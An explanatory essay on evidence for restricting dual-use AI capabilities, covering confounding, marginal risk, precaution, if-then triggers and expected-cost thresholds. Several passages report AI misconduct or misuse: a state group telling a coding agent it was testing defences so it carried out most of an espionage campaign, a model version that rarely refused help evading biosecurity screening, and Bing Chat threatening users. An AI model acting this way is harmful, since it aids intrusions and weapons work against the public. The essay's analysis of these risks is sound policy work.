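# Causal and correlational evidence for restricting access to dual-use AI capabilities

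## What causation means when access to an AI capability is restricted

A dual-use AI capability is one that helps people with legitimate work and also helps people who mean serious harm. The standard example comes from biology. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) notes that much of the knowledge needed to make a vaccine is also needed to make a biological weapon. The two uses are even closer in computer security, because finding an unknown flaw is the first step in both repairing a program and breaking into it. In a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran for automated security systems, the entrants found 18 unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. In September 2025 the AI developer Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group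 using its coding agent to spy on roughly thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the operators told the agent it was testing defences, and that it did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

Developers and governments restrict access to dual-use AI capabilities because they believe access causes harm. Critics of a restriction often answer that the harm would have happened anyway. Both claims are about causes, but people often support them with other kinds of evidence, such as the number of attacks that involved an AI system.

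A restriction is any measure that narrows who can use a capability, or for what. Mild restrictions include refusing a request or sending it to a weaker model. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes such rerouting for many questions about biology and cybersecurity. Identity checks go a step further. OpenAI sorts users of its security products into tiers. Most people get the ordinary refusals, while users approved for "Daybreak Blue" get fewer refusals on some models for work such as malware analysis. "Daybreak Red", which individuals cannot apply for, loosens restrictions on the strongest general models and gives access to specialised cyber models, the newest of which requires separate approval. Some developers restrict an entire system to selected users. Google DeepMind, for example, limits its protein-design tool AlphaProteo to select researchers, according to the *International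 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Withholding a model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it, is even more severe, because every user then has to go through the developer's servers. A developer can also keep a capability out of the model by filtering the training data. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* proposes a variant in which training isolates subjects such as virology, so that a developer can grant them to some users and deny them to others. A legal ban is the most severe restriction. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The order covered even the company's foreign employees, according to the Anthropic statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched both models off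 for everybody.

Whoever imposes a restriction can usually lift it. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that one of the two models, Fable 5, returned on 1 July. A developer can loosen a filter in an afternoon, but restoring a capability that was left out in training requires more training. Lifting a ban also does not make up for what users lost in the meantime, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and allied governments lost access without warning or contractual remedy. Publishing a model's weights, however, is irreversible, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses. Copies stay on other people's machines, where the developer cannot monitor them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) raises the possibility that users who train such a model further may recover abilities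 the developer tried to suppress.

### Effects and comparisons

Two things are correlated when they occur together more or less often than chance would produce. Causation is defined by a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if one thing, such as access to a model, had been different. Access caused a break-in if the break-in happened with access and would not have happened without it. A confounder is a factor that affects both AI use and harm, so the two can be correlated even if neither causes the other.

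The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives a medical example of the danger of confusing correlation with causation. Suppose aspirin halves the risk of dying within five years, but doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with bad hearts, so those who take it die one and a half times as often as those who don't. A doctor who mistook this correlation for an effect would withhold a drug that saves lives. The state of the patient's heart is the confounder, and here it is strong enough to give the correlation the opposite sign from the effect.

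Statisticians write the difference down with potential outcomes. For each person, let Y(1) be the outcome if that person has access to the capability and Y(0) the outcome if the same person does not. If the outcome is a successful attack, each is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The effect of access on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can ever observe it, because a person either has access or doesn't, and one of the two numbers is always missing. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The statistician's way round it is to give up on the individual and ask about the average over a whole population:

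E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E[ ] means the average, the first term is the rate of successful attacks if everyone had access, and the second is the rate if no one did. Records of real attacks supply a different quantity. They give the rate among people who used AI (write A = 1 for them) and the rate among people who did not (A = 0). A little algebra connects the two:

E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0] = (E[Y(1) | A=1] − E[Y(0) | A=1]) + (E[Y(0) | A=1] − E[Y(0) | A=0])

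The first bracket is the effect of AI on the people who used it. The second is the difference in outcomes that confounders would have produced between users and non-users if none of them had had AI. If users and non-users would have fared alike, both with access and without it, that difference is zero and the simple comparison between the groups gives the average effect for everyone.

Randomly assigning access is the surest way to make two groups alike, because it spreads skill, motive and money evenly between them, apart from chance differences. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an organisation whose performance improves as its staff take up AI. The improvement may have occurred because keener people adopted AI first, or because management reorganised the organisation that same year. Random assignment deals with both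 explanations, provided that the control group does not use AI too. But researchers cannot randomise access and then wait to see which participants commit a crime. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), which American judges consult, describes the same obstacle in research on poisons, where ethics forbid deliberate exposure and epidemiologists must instead observe people who happened to be exposed. With AI, researchers can randomise access as long as they measure performance on a harmless stand-in task.

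The notation assumes, among other things, that "with access" and "without access" have definite meanings. Holland insists that a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative, so the meaning of "without access" depends on what people would use instead. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's harmful uplift relative to conventional tools such as search engines. Including rival models among the alternatives gives a smaller estimate from the same facts, which is the idea behind "marginal risk". "With access" is also ambiguous, because a user subject to all of the model's refusals and a user with Daybreak Red approval both have access but receive different treatments.

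A further assumption is that one person's access does not affect other people's outcomes. *Causal Inference* calls the failure of this assumption interference, and notes that it is common with contagious diseases. It should also be common with hacking. An attacker with a strong model can write a tool and sell it to people who have no model, while a defender with the same model can fix the vulnerability before anyone exploits it. An attacker's outcome without access, Y(0), then depends on who else has access. A comparison of individuals can therefore miss much of a ban's effect, because a ban changes access for many people at once.

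### Four questions

Arguments about restriction tend to run together four questions that need different evidence:

1. Does access raise a person's ability to do a harmful task?
2. Does greater ability raise the rate of harm?
3. Did a model produce this particular harm?
4. Would a restriction lower harm?

Lawyers and epidemiologists distinguish general causation, whether an agent can cause a disease, from specific causation, whether it caused one person's disease (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011, *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*). For AI, general causation is whether access to a capability raises the rate of a kind of harm, so it covers the questions about both ability and rate. Specific causation is whether access caused a particular harm. Holland makes a similar distinction between the effects of causes, which he thinks statistics can measure, and the causes of effects, which an investigator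 wants to know after an attack.

An increase in ability does not necessarily lead to an increase in harm. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. It also reports a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a multistage procedure. Help with writing a protocol may therefore not translate into success in the laboratory, and even someone who succeeds there is still some way from releasing a pathogen. In CSIS's account, AI can bring people closer to causing harm without removing the final barrier. Someone who has learned from a model how uranium enrichment works, for example, still has no centrifuges. Fewer obstacles remain in computer security, where the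 whole operation happens on machines. Even there, Woodward and Rogoyski find that the campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which suggests that extra ability does most damage where defences are already poor. Harm also requires intent, which a model may not increase even if it makes many people more capable.

Even if access raises the rate of harm, it does not follow that a model caused a particular case. *Causal Inference* gives an example in which an exposure triples the risk of harm, from 1 in a million people to 3 in a million. If the exposure never protects anyone, one in three of the exposed people who were harmed would have been harmed anyway, but the rates do not show which ones. Estimating the probability that the exposure caused one person's harm requires further assumptions, which belong with the discussion of tracing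 particular harms.

Less obviously, the inference also fails in the other direction, because an average effect of zero does not rule out effects on individuals. The same textbook gives the hypothetical example of a family of twenty people, ten of whom would die if all twenty had a heart transplant and ten of whom would die if none did. The transplant has no average effect, but it changes the outcome for twelve of them, killing six and saving six. Similarly, an AI model could enable one intrusion and help a defender stop another. The overall rate of intrusions would not change, even though AI would have caused the first one.

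Proof that a model caused harm also does not settle whether restricting it would help, because attackers may switch to another model. In July 2026 British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model about to become open-weight, on a simulated corporate network. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it got all the way through in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models with their safeguards switched off. Attackers who lost access to the closed models would therefore still have a weaker substitute. A restriction can also affect defenders. After intruding AI agents from an OpenAI test reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, according to CSIS. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues for differential access, in which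 authorised users keep cyber capabilities that developers limit for everyone else. Whether that arrangement lowers harm depends on who is authorised and what everyone else does in response, and measuring the model's ability cannot establish either.

### A thousand attackers

Raw counts can make an AI model look useful to attackers when it is not. Suppose 1,000 attackers each attempt one break-in, 800 with an AI model and 200 without. Suppose also that the model does not help them, so one attacker in ten succeeds either way. There will be 80 successful attacks with AI and 20 without, and a newspaper could correctly report that AI featured in 80 per cent of successful attacks. But AI also featured in 80 per cent of the failures (720 of 900), because 80 per cent of attackers use it.

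Comparing success rates, which here are 10 per cent in both groups, solves this only if the groups are otherwise alike. Suppose half the attackers are skilled and succeed 30 per cent of the time, half are unskilled and succeed 5 per cent of the time, and the model still helps neither. Skilled people follow the technology and adopt it sooner, so the model's users would succeed more often than non-users even though it doesn't help them.

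| | AI users | Successful | Non-users | Successful |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Skilled (500) | 480 | 144 (30%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Unskilled (500) | 320 | 16 (5%) | 180 | 9 (5%) |
| All (1,000) | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 15 (7.5%) |

In the table, AI users and non-users of the same skill level succeed at the same rate. The tool looks dangerous on the bottom line, where 20 per cent of users succeed compared with 7.5 per cent of non-users, only because 60 per cent of users are skilled, compared with 10 per cent of non-users. In the notation above, E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0] is 0.125, while E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] is zero.

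Splitting the table by skill worked because skill was the only confounder and it was recorded. Real investigators seldom know how skilled an attacker was, and they would need to know the attacker's skill *before* access. Holland separates variables that are fixed before exposure from those that exposure can change, and skill can easily be the second kind. If a model turns novices into competent intruders and the investigator rates their skill afterwards, they will be counted as skilled and the split will hide a real effect. The table also includes only 20 skilled attackers without AI, six of whom succeeded, so two or three lucky break-ins would noticeably change the comparison.

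Another hypothetical case reverses the pattern of adoption. Unskilled attackers rely on the model because they can do little without it, and many skilled attackers prefer their own tools. This time the model does help, adding ten percentage points to any attacker's chance of success.

| | AI users | Successful | Non-users | Successful |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Skilled (500) | 320 | 128 (40%) | 180 | 54 (30%) |
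| Unskilled (500) | 480 | 72 (15%) | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| All (1,000) | 800 | 200 (25%) | 200 | 55 (27.5%) |

AI users now succeed slightly less often than non-users, 25 per cent against 27.5, although AI helped every group that used it. AI raised the users' success rate by 10 percentage points, but they were less skilled and without it would have succeeded 12.5 points less often than non-users. As in the aspirin example, the records contain only the combined result of the two differences.

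It is hard to predict which of these two patterns will occur. A state-sponsored group ran the 2025 espionage campaign, which fits the pattern of skilled attackers adopting AI early. Woodward and Rogoyski also foresee fairly unsophisticated actors renting a capable model to do what once took an experienced team, which fits the last table. In that table, the 800 AI users succeeded 200 times, but would have succeeded only about 120 times without AI. If the model never spoiled an attack that would otherwise have worked, it caused roughly 80 break-ins, yet an official who looked only at the table's bottom line would conclude that it caused none.

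## How much evidence a restriction should require

Officials deciding on a restriction usually have test results, a few incidents and some expert opinion. They rarely have the success rates in the tables above, let alone a record of each attacker's skill. They must choose an evidentiary standard (how strong the evidence must be before they may act) and assign the burden of proof (who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is missing). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their predicament the "evidence dilemma". As the law firm Wiggin summarises it, policymakers can act quickly on limited evidence and perhaps inhibit innovation, or wait for better evidence and perhaps intervene too late.

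### Showing marginal risk first

One answer puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. They should first show that the model adds risk beyond what search engines, older software and other available models already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out what this would involve for open-weight models. They adapted a method from computer security and divided the analysis into six steps:

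1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency need separate analyses.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models. Criminals sent fraudulent emails long before they had language models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given those risks and defences. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds little.
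5. Work out how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, perhaps by using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the steps to seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons. They judged the analysis incomplete in six. They added that these six studies might still be right, but did not on their own show that open-weight models had increased the risk to society.

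Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions about their two examples. They considered the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws low, because attackers already had tools for the job and defenders could use the new ones too. They found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users could adapt an open-weight image model to depict a particular person, people with no editing skill could then use the adapted version, and there were already victims. The framework can therefore support a finding of harm, although in this case the finding came too late to help much. The models were already public and some could run on a phone, so Kapoor and colleagues recommended acting against the adapted versions and the images themselves.

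This kind of evidence can go out of date before anyone acts on it. The "low" verdict on software flaws relied partly on there being no known cases of malicious users succeeding with an open-weight model. It also assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Two years later, Kimi K3 had some success in the simulated network attack described earlier. Kapoor and colleagues can reply that they expected the risk to change and offered the framework for repeated use. They also acknowledged that it leaves out unknown kinds of risk and provides no way to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers. Nor does the framework specify what to do while the evidence it requires is missing.

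Three of the authors, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, have since taken a broader position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that do not depend on restricting access to models. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, the most neglected of these defences. If they are right about availability, even conclusive proof of marginal risk would not justify many restrictions, because attackers would get the capability elsewhere.

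### Whether small steps add up

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. With a post-AI baseline, every new model can appear to add little risk while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls this "risk creep". The forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can make each release's marginal risk as small as it likes by progressing at the same speed in smaller steps.

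Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 2 per cent before AI, each new model adds half a percentage point, and a rule forbids any model that adds more than one point. After twelve models, the chance is 8 per cent, even though every model has passed. If the rule instead limited the total increase over the pre-AI level to one point, the third model would fail, because the first three together add one and a half points.

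The objection is therefore correct that a rule comparing each model only with its predecessor puts no limit on total risk. But a fixed baseline can mislead too. It would attribute one and a half points of risk to the third model, although blocking that model would prevent only half a point because the first two would still be available. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a fixed standard could handicap a careful developer while less careful ones carry on. An official needs the fixed baseline to judge whether the total risk has become intolerable, and the current baseline to judge how much restricting this model would reduce it.

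The comparison is especially unreliable when the baseline is a competitor's model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six developers' policies refer to this baseline in some form. The argument for it is that if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, relaxing one's own will hardly change the total risk. Williams and colleagues reply that, for deliberate misuse, this is true only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. They doubt all three conditions, especially the last. For instance, attackers may use the best-known model and become more dangerous when its safeguards weaken. Relaxing safeguards to match a rival's also lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else.

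Even perfectly measured marginal risks can mislead when several developers act at once. A reader's comment on *marginal risk is bs* imagines three developers with independent 80 per cent risks. If these are risks of a disaster, the chance of at least one is 99.2 per cent, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96 per cent. Each developer's marginal contribution is therefore 3.2 points, and a rule that allowed five points would let all three continue. Williams and colleagues make a similar point with a worker exposed at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Precautions at any single mine would not have saved the worker, yet the mines together caused the disease. In cases like these, the relevant counterfactual is a restriction on all the developers together, and assessing them one at a time will miss its effect.

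### A high bar is also a choice

Refusing to restrict access until there is strong evidence has consequences of its own. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence leads policymakers to systematically neglect certain risks. Its examples of people who set the standard too high include the investor Martin Casado, who wrote that regulators should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks" of AI. It also cites members of Congress and California's governor, who opposed a state bill on advanced models partly because it addressed harms that nobody had yet observed.

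Casper and colleagues think the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Researchers also learn more about effects that are easy to measure in a laboratory than about effects on society. And a good safety record can be weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it.

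Casper and colleagues argue from history that industries have exploited the demand for evidence. In 1965 a cancer doctor testifying to the US Congress about tobacco opposed any action that lacked "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that the science of climate change was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In both debates, as in those over acid rain and the ozone layer, companies with money at stake promoted doubt about the science and then cited that doubt as a reason to wait. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with its campaign of delay, later broke with the company and concluded that "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

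The history of tobacco and fossil fuels shows that a call for more evidence can be a delaying tactic. It is weaker evidence that any particular call is one, because in both cases the feared harm turned out to be real. To know how often waiting is a mistake, we would also have to count the feared technologies that proved harmless. A company's interest in delay doesn't settle whether its objection is correct either, since it may be right that a study has no control group.

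Casper and colleagues can accept much of this, because they don't conclude that governments should restrict AI on thin evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In the food industry, for example, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutritional labels is a process rule. They concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, since many of these are meant to produce the missing evidence.

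One proposal lists fifteen goals for rules on advanced AI. Developers would have to register advanced models, assess their risks, allow outside assessments, monitor how people use the models after release, and report serious incidents. Governments would protect whistleblowers and set up institutes to study AI. These rules would help answer the causal questions in the previous section, though some would help more than others. Incident reports alone show only how many attacks involved AI. Monitoring could also show how many people used the same capability without attacking anyone.

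The obvious objections are that paperwork burdens developers and that the information may lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply to the first that leading developers have already promised to do many of these things. The information would lead to stricter rules only if it persuaded policymakers to adopt them, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

Supporters of evidence-based policy have moved towards the same conclusion. In a 2024 statement, Bommasani and others held that highly committal policies should meet a high evidentiary standard. Casper and colleagues criticised the statement for being vague about how to get the evidence. Stanford HAI's interview *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) introduces the article that Bommasani and nineteen co-authors published in *Science* the following July. They ask governments to encourage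 testing before release, with the conditions of each test made public, and to protect independent researchers who look for dangers in good faith. In the interview, Bommasani acknowledges that people have used the desire for evidence to obstruct governance, and says that fields differ over what counts as credible evidence. Health policy relies on observed outcomes such as the results of randomised trials, while economic policy also accepts forecasts. A government that accepted only observed outcomes would have little evidence about a harm that has never happened.

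So the two groups largely agree about rules that produce evidence, but neither group's proposals settle what to do about access to a dangerous capability in the years before the evidence comes in.

### Precaution

Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, officials should restrict a capability whenever they cannot rule out severe harm. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to provide access, so the capability stays restricted if the evidence is missing.

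The case for precaution is strongest for harms that are sudden and irreversible. The Frontier Model Forum gives these features as reasons for prevention, because developers may get no adequate warning and have no time to react. If a restriction required evidence of actual harm, it would come only after a disaster such as the release of a contagious pathogen.

But restrictions carry risks too. A filter that blocks questions about viruses may also block someone working on a vaccine, and the order of June 2026 cut off defenders along with everyone else. Nobody can rule out that a researcher who lost access would have stopped the next epidemic. Applied consistently, the strong principle rules out both granting and denying access, so it can't guide the decision.

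It is also stricter than the standards in aviation and nuclear power, which people think of as cautious industries but which limit the risk of severe harm rather than rule it out. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that US aviation guidance tolerates failures that would prevent a safe landing if their probability is at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

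Defenders of precaution can fall back on a weaker version, in which the severity and irreversibility of a harm lower the standard of evidence without removing it. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, wants a credible pathway to extreme harm before a risk gets special treatment, though the harm may be unlikely. This version is much easier to defend because it requires some evidence and can account for the dangers of restriction. But it needs a way to determine how far the standard should fall, and people who agree on the principle can disagree completely about that.

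### Triggers agreed in advance

Another proposal is to agree in advance on what evidence would trigger a restriction. In an "if-then commitment", a developer or government promises that certain safeguards must be in place if a model turns out to have a certain capability. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes an example from Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of the idea. If a model can stand in for an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons, the developer may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found commitments of this general form in all the developers' policies it examined.

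People who disagree about the future can still agree on a trigger for restrictions. Someone who thinks dangerous models are decades away gives up little by accepting restrictions that would start only when one arrives. The *Science* article recommends research on protocols with such triggers for the same reason. Fixing the trigger early also makes it harder to change the standard later, when a developer has a finished model to sell or a critic has a frightening test result to publicise.

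Most triggers, however, are capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A model can cross one without anyone having shown that access raises the rate of harm. Whoever sets the trigger therefore has to argue in advance that access would cause more harm, and if that argument is poor, keeping the commitment will mean acting on a mistake.

Test results can also be inconclusive. Williams and colleagues recount that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for them. In effect, Anthropic put the burden of proof on releasing the model without the protections, but a developer whose commitments don't cover inconclusive tests is free to decide the other way.

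Enforcement is also a problem, because a company can rewrite a threshold it set itself. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, observed that companies had largely defined the thresholds themselves, just as their models were starting to approach them. Transformer argues that governments should require developers to commit to thresholds and keep to them, but should not yet dictate the details, since nobody knows enough about which capabilities to test for. This would stop companies from breaking their commitments, but they could still make weak ones. Transformer also suggests passing the law early, because legislation started only after a model has crossed a threshold could take another two years.

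### The expected-cost rule

All four positions involve a trade-off between two mistakes, restricting a harmless capability and leaving a harmful one available. A simple calculation makes the trade-off explicit. Let

- p be the probability that access causes the harm,
- L the expected loss if it does,
- r the share of that loss that the restriction would prevent, and
- C the cost of the restriction, including what legitimate users lose.

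Without the restriction, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss falls to p × L × (1 − r), but society also pays C. Restricting is the cheaper option when

p × L × (1 − r) + C < p × L

which simplifies to

p × L × r > C

The left side is the loss the restriction can be expected to prevent. Dividing both sides by L × r gives the standard of evidence, p > C / (L × r).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a restriction would cost $50 million and prevent 30 per cent (r) of a $2 billion harm (L). L × r is then $600 million, so the threshold for p, the probability that access causes the harm, is 50/600, or about 8 per cent. An official should restrict access even if the odds are ten to one against access causing the harm. An official who required "more likely than not" might believe that p was 49 per cent and still refuse to spend $50 million to prevent an expected loss of $294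 million.

The rule doesn't always favour restriction. If the harm would cost only $200 million, the threshold rises to 83 per cent. If L stays at $2 billion but most attackers can switch to another model, so that r falls to 0.05, the threshold is 50 per cent. With r at 0.02, the restriction would cost more than it could save even if access were certain to cause the harm. Evidence about whether attackers can switch can therefore matter as much as evidence about the model.

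New evidence changes p, the probability that access causes the harm. Suppose an official starts out 40 per cent confident that access causes the harm by greatly increasing what attackers can do. Researchers then run a controlled trial that would miss a real effect of that size 20 per cent of the time and, if there were no effect, would correctly report none 95 per cent of the time. If the trial finds no effect, the official's confidence should fall to about 12 per cent.

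It helps to imagine 1,000 such situations. In 400 of them the effect is real, and the trial misses it in 80. In the other 600 there is no effect, and the trial reports none in 570. That makes 650 trials with a null result, 80 of them wrong:

p = (0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 0.08 / 0.65 ≈ 12%

The trial has cut the probability by more than two-thirds, to 12 per cent, but the official should still restrict access because that is above the 8 per cent threshold. A restriction can therefore be justified even when a study has found no effect. A second, independent trial with the same result would lower the probability to about 3 per cent, and the official should then lift the restriction.

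The conclusion depends on where the official starts. Anyone whose initial estimate was above about 30 per cent will still favour the restriction after one null trial, and anyone who started lower will not, so two reasonable people can read the same study and disagree about what to do. The quality of the trial matters as well. If it had so few participants that it would miss a real effect half the time, the null result would lower p only to 26 per cent. The calculation also simplifies by allowing just two possibilities, a large effect or none. Real trials may face a moderate effect, which they are more likely to miss. (Actual null results are the business of the section on controlled trials.)

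### Reversibility and waiting for a better study

The rule so far treats the decision as final. In practice, an official may be able to act now and revise the decision when a better study comes out, which can change the threshold substantially.

Suppose that the $50 million and the $2 billion build up evenly over two years, and that a study due in six months will settle whether access causes the harm. If the official can impose or lift the restriction at any time, today's decision affects only the next six months. The costs and losses for those months are each a quarter of their two-year totals, so the threshold remains 8 per cent. At p = 12 per cent, the official should restrict now and lift the restriction if the study finds that access does not cause the harm.

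Now suppose the decision is whether to publish a model's weights, which no one can recall once they are out. Withholding them for six months costs $12.5 million and preserves the chance to act on the study. If access does cause harm, withholding prevents $150 million of losses during those six months and allows a further saving of $412.5 million, after costs, over the remaining eighteen. Withholding is therefore worthwhile if p, the probability that access causes harm, multiplied by $562.5 million exceeds $12.5 million, which requires p to be above about 2 per cent.

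The threshold rises when it is the restriction that cannot be undone. A developer might leave a capability out of a model in training and be unable to restore it within the two years. Keeping access open for six months, then imposing an ordinary restriction if the study confirms the harm, is worth p × $412.5 million. The permanent restriction is worth p × $600 million − $50 million, which is more only when p is above about 27 per cent.

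| What the official cannot undo | Choice before the study reports | Restrict now if p is above |
| :--- | :--- | ---: |
| Nothing | Temporary restriction or open access | 8% |
| Access | Withhold the weights or publish them | 2% |
| The restriction | Remove the capability or leave access open | 27% |

At p = 12 per cent, the official should withhold the weights but should not remove the capability in training, although the evidence of harm is the same in both cases. Precaution, more precisely, means requiring less evidence for a restriction when granting access is irreversible, and more when the restriction itself is irreversible.

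Waiting has value here only because a study is coming and the official will act on it. If nobody has started one, waiting for more evidence means leaving access open indefinitely, as Casper and colleagues complained. Real studies are also less reliable than this hypothetical one, so waiting is usually worth less than these figures imply.

### When p and L are guesses

The numbers in the example are invented, and real estimates may not be much better. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote about the risk from human-level AI, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." Engineers can estimate the risk from a nuclear plant partly from records of how often its components fail, but no such record exists for biological attacks by people who had help from a language model.

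If p could be anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent and L from $200 million to $20 billion, then with r at 0.3 the restriction prevents an expected loss of between $600,000 and $1.2 billion. The restriction costs $50 million, which is well inside that range. An official could therefore justify imposing or rejecting it by choosing suitable estimates, and the arithmetic would make the choice look more rigorous than it was.

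Extreme losses make the problem worse. If L is $100 trillion, roughly a year of world economic output, the threshold falls to about one in 600,000. An official could not determine from any trial or set of incidents whether the true probability was one in 600,000 or one in six million, so the decision depends on the size of the imagined catastrophe. Opponents can likewise inflate C by imagining that the restriction prevents the discovery of a cure. The strong precautionary principle had the same difficulty.

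Averaging also leaves out questions that more data would not settle. The rule adds the losses of users who lose a capability to the losses of people an attack would hurt, though these are mostly different people. It treats a certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion as equally bad, although a society might reasonably pay extra to avoid ruin. When attackers can easily switch models, each developer applying the rule alone will find that r is close to zero, even if a joint restriction would easily satisfy the rule.

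Koessler and colleagues conclude that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis of a decision. They also worry that a strict limit on estimated risk would encourage companies to produce low estimates. They recommend using risk estimates mainly to help choose capability thresholds, then deciding about particular models mostly by testing their capabilities. Someone still has to guess p and L, but the guesses can be made and debated in public before a company has a finished model waiting for release.

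The rule is more useful when an official works backwards from it to find the value of p at which the decision changes. With the original figures, that value is 8 per cent. Estimating p is hard, but the official has to decide only whether it is above or below 8 per cent, and people who disagree about the exact number may agree about that. If the decision is the same for every plausible value of L and r, the official does not need better estimates of them. If it changes with r, the official should find out whether attackers would switch to another model before paying for another test of this one.

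## Tests of the model alone and risk estimates built on them

When a developer decides whether to release a model, the public has not yet used it and it has harmed nobody. Most of the evidence about its dangers comes from capability evaluations, which require neither human users nor actual harm. Testers give the model a fixed set of tasks, grade its answers, and compare its score with those of earlier models or human experts.

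Tests of the model alone are also fast, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, got access to OpenAI's new model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later, and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio tested several versions with different safeguards, including one with none, because refusals can hide what a model can do. It found strong performance in biology but no sudden jump over earlier models. It also found that one version, with OpenAI's separate filtering system switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused all of these requests. A study with human participants would almost certainly have taken longer than three weeks to lead to that correction.

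### Virology questions and simulated break-ins

The best-known biological evaluation is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. Its 322 questions combine text and images and cover troubleshooting laboratory procedures, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026). Virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22.1 per cent of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8 per cent right and outscored 94 per cent of the virologists.

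Those figures made the test famous, but o3 still got most of the questions wrong. The virologists' low score shows how hard the questions were. It doesn't show that virologists can't run experiments, since in a laboratory they can ask a colleague or try again. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that a score can overstate ability if the model was trained on material similar to the questions.

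AI models now commonly outscore experts on such questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test as a set of multiple-choice questions about practical work with dangerous microbes, such as isolating them and avoiding contamination. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the developer Reflection in November 2026, reports that thirteen models scored between 48.3 and 61 per cent on the test, against an expert reference of 31 per cent.

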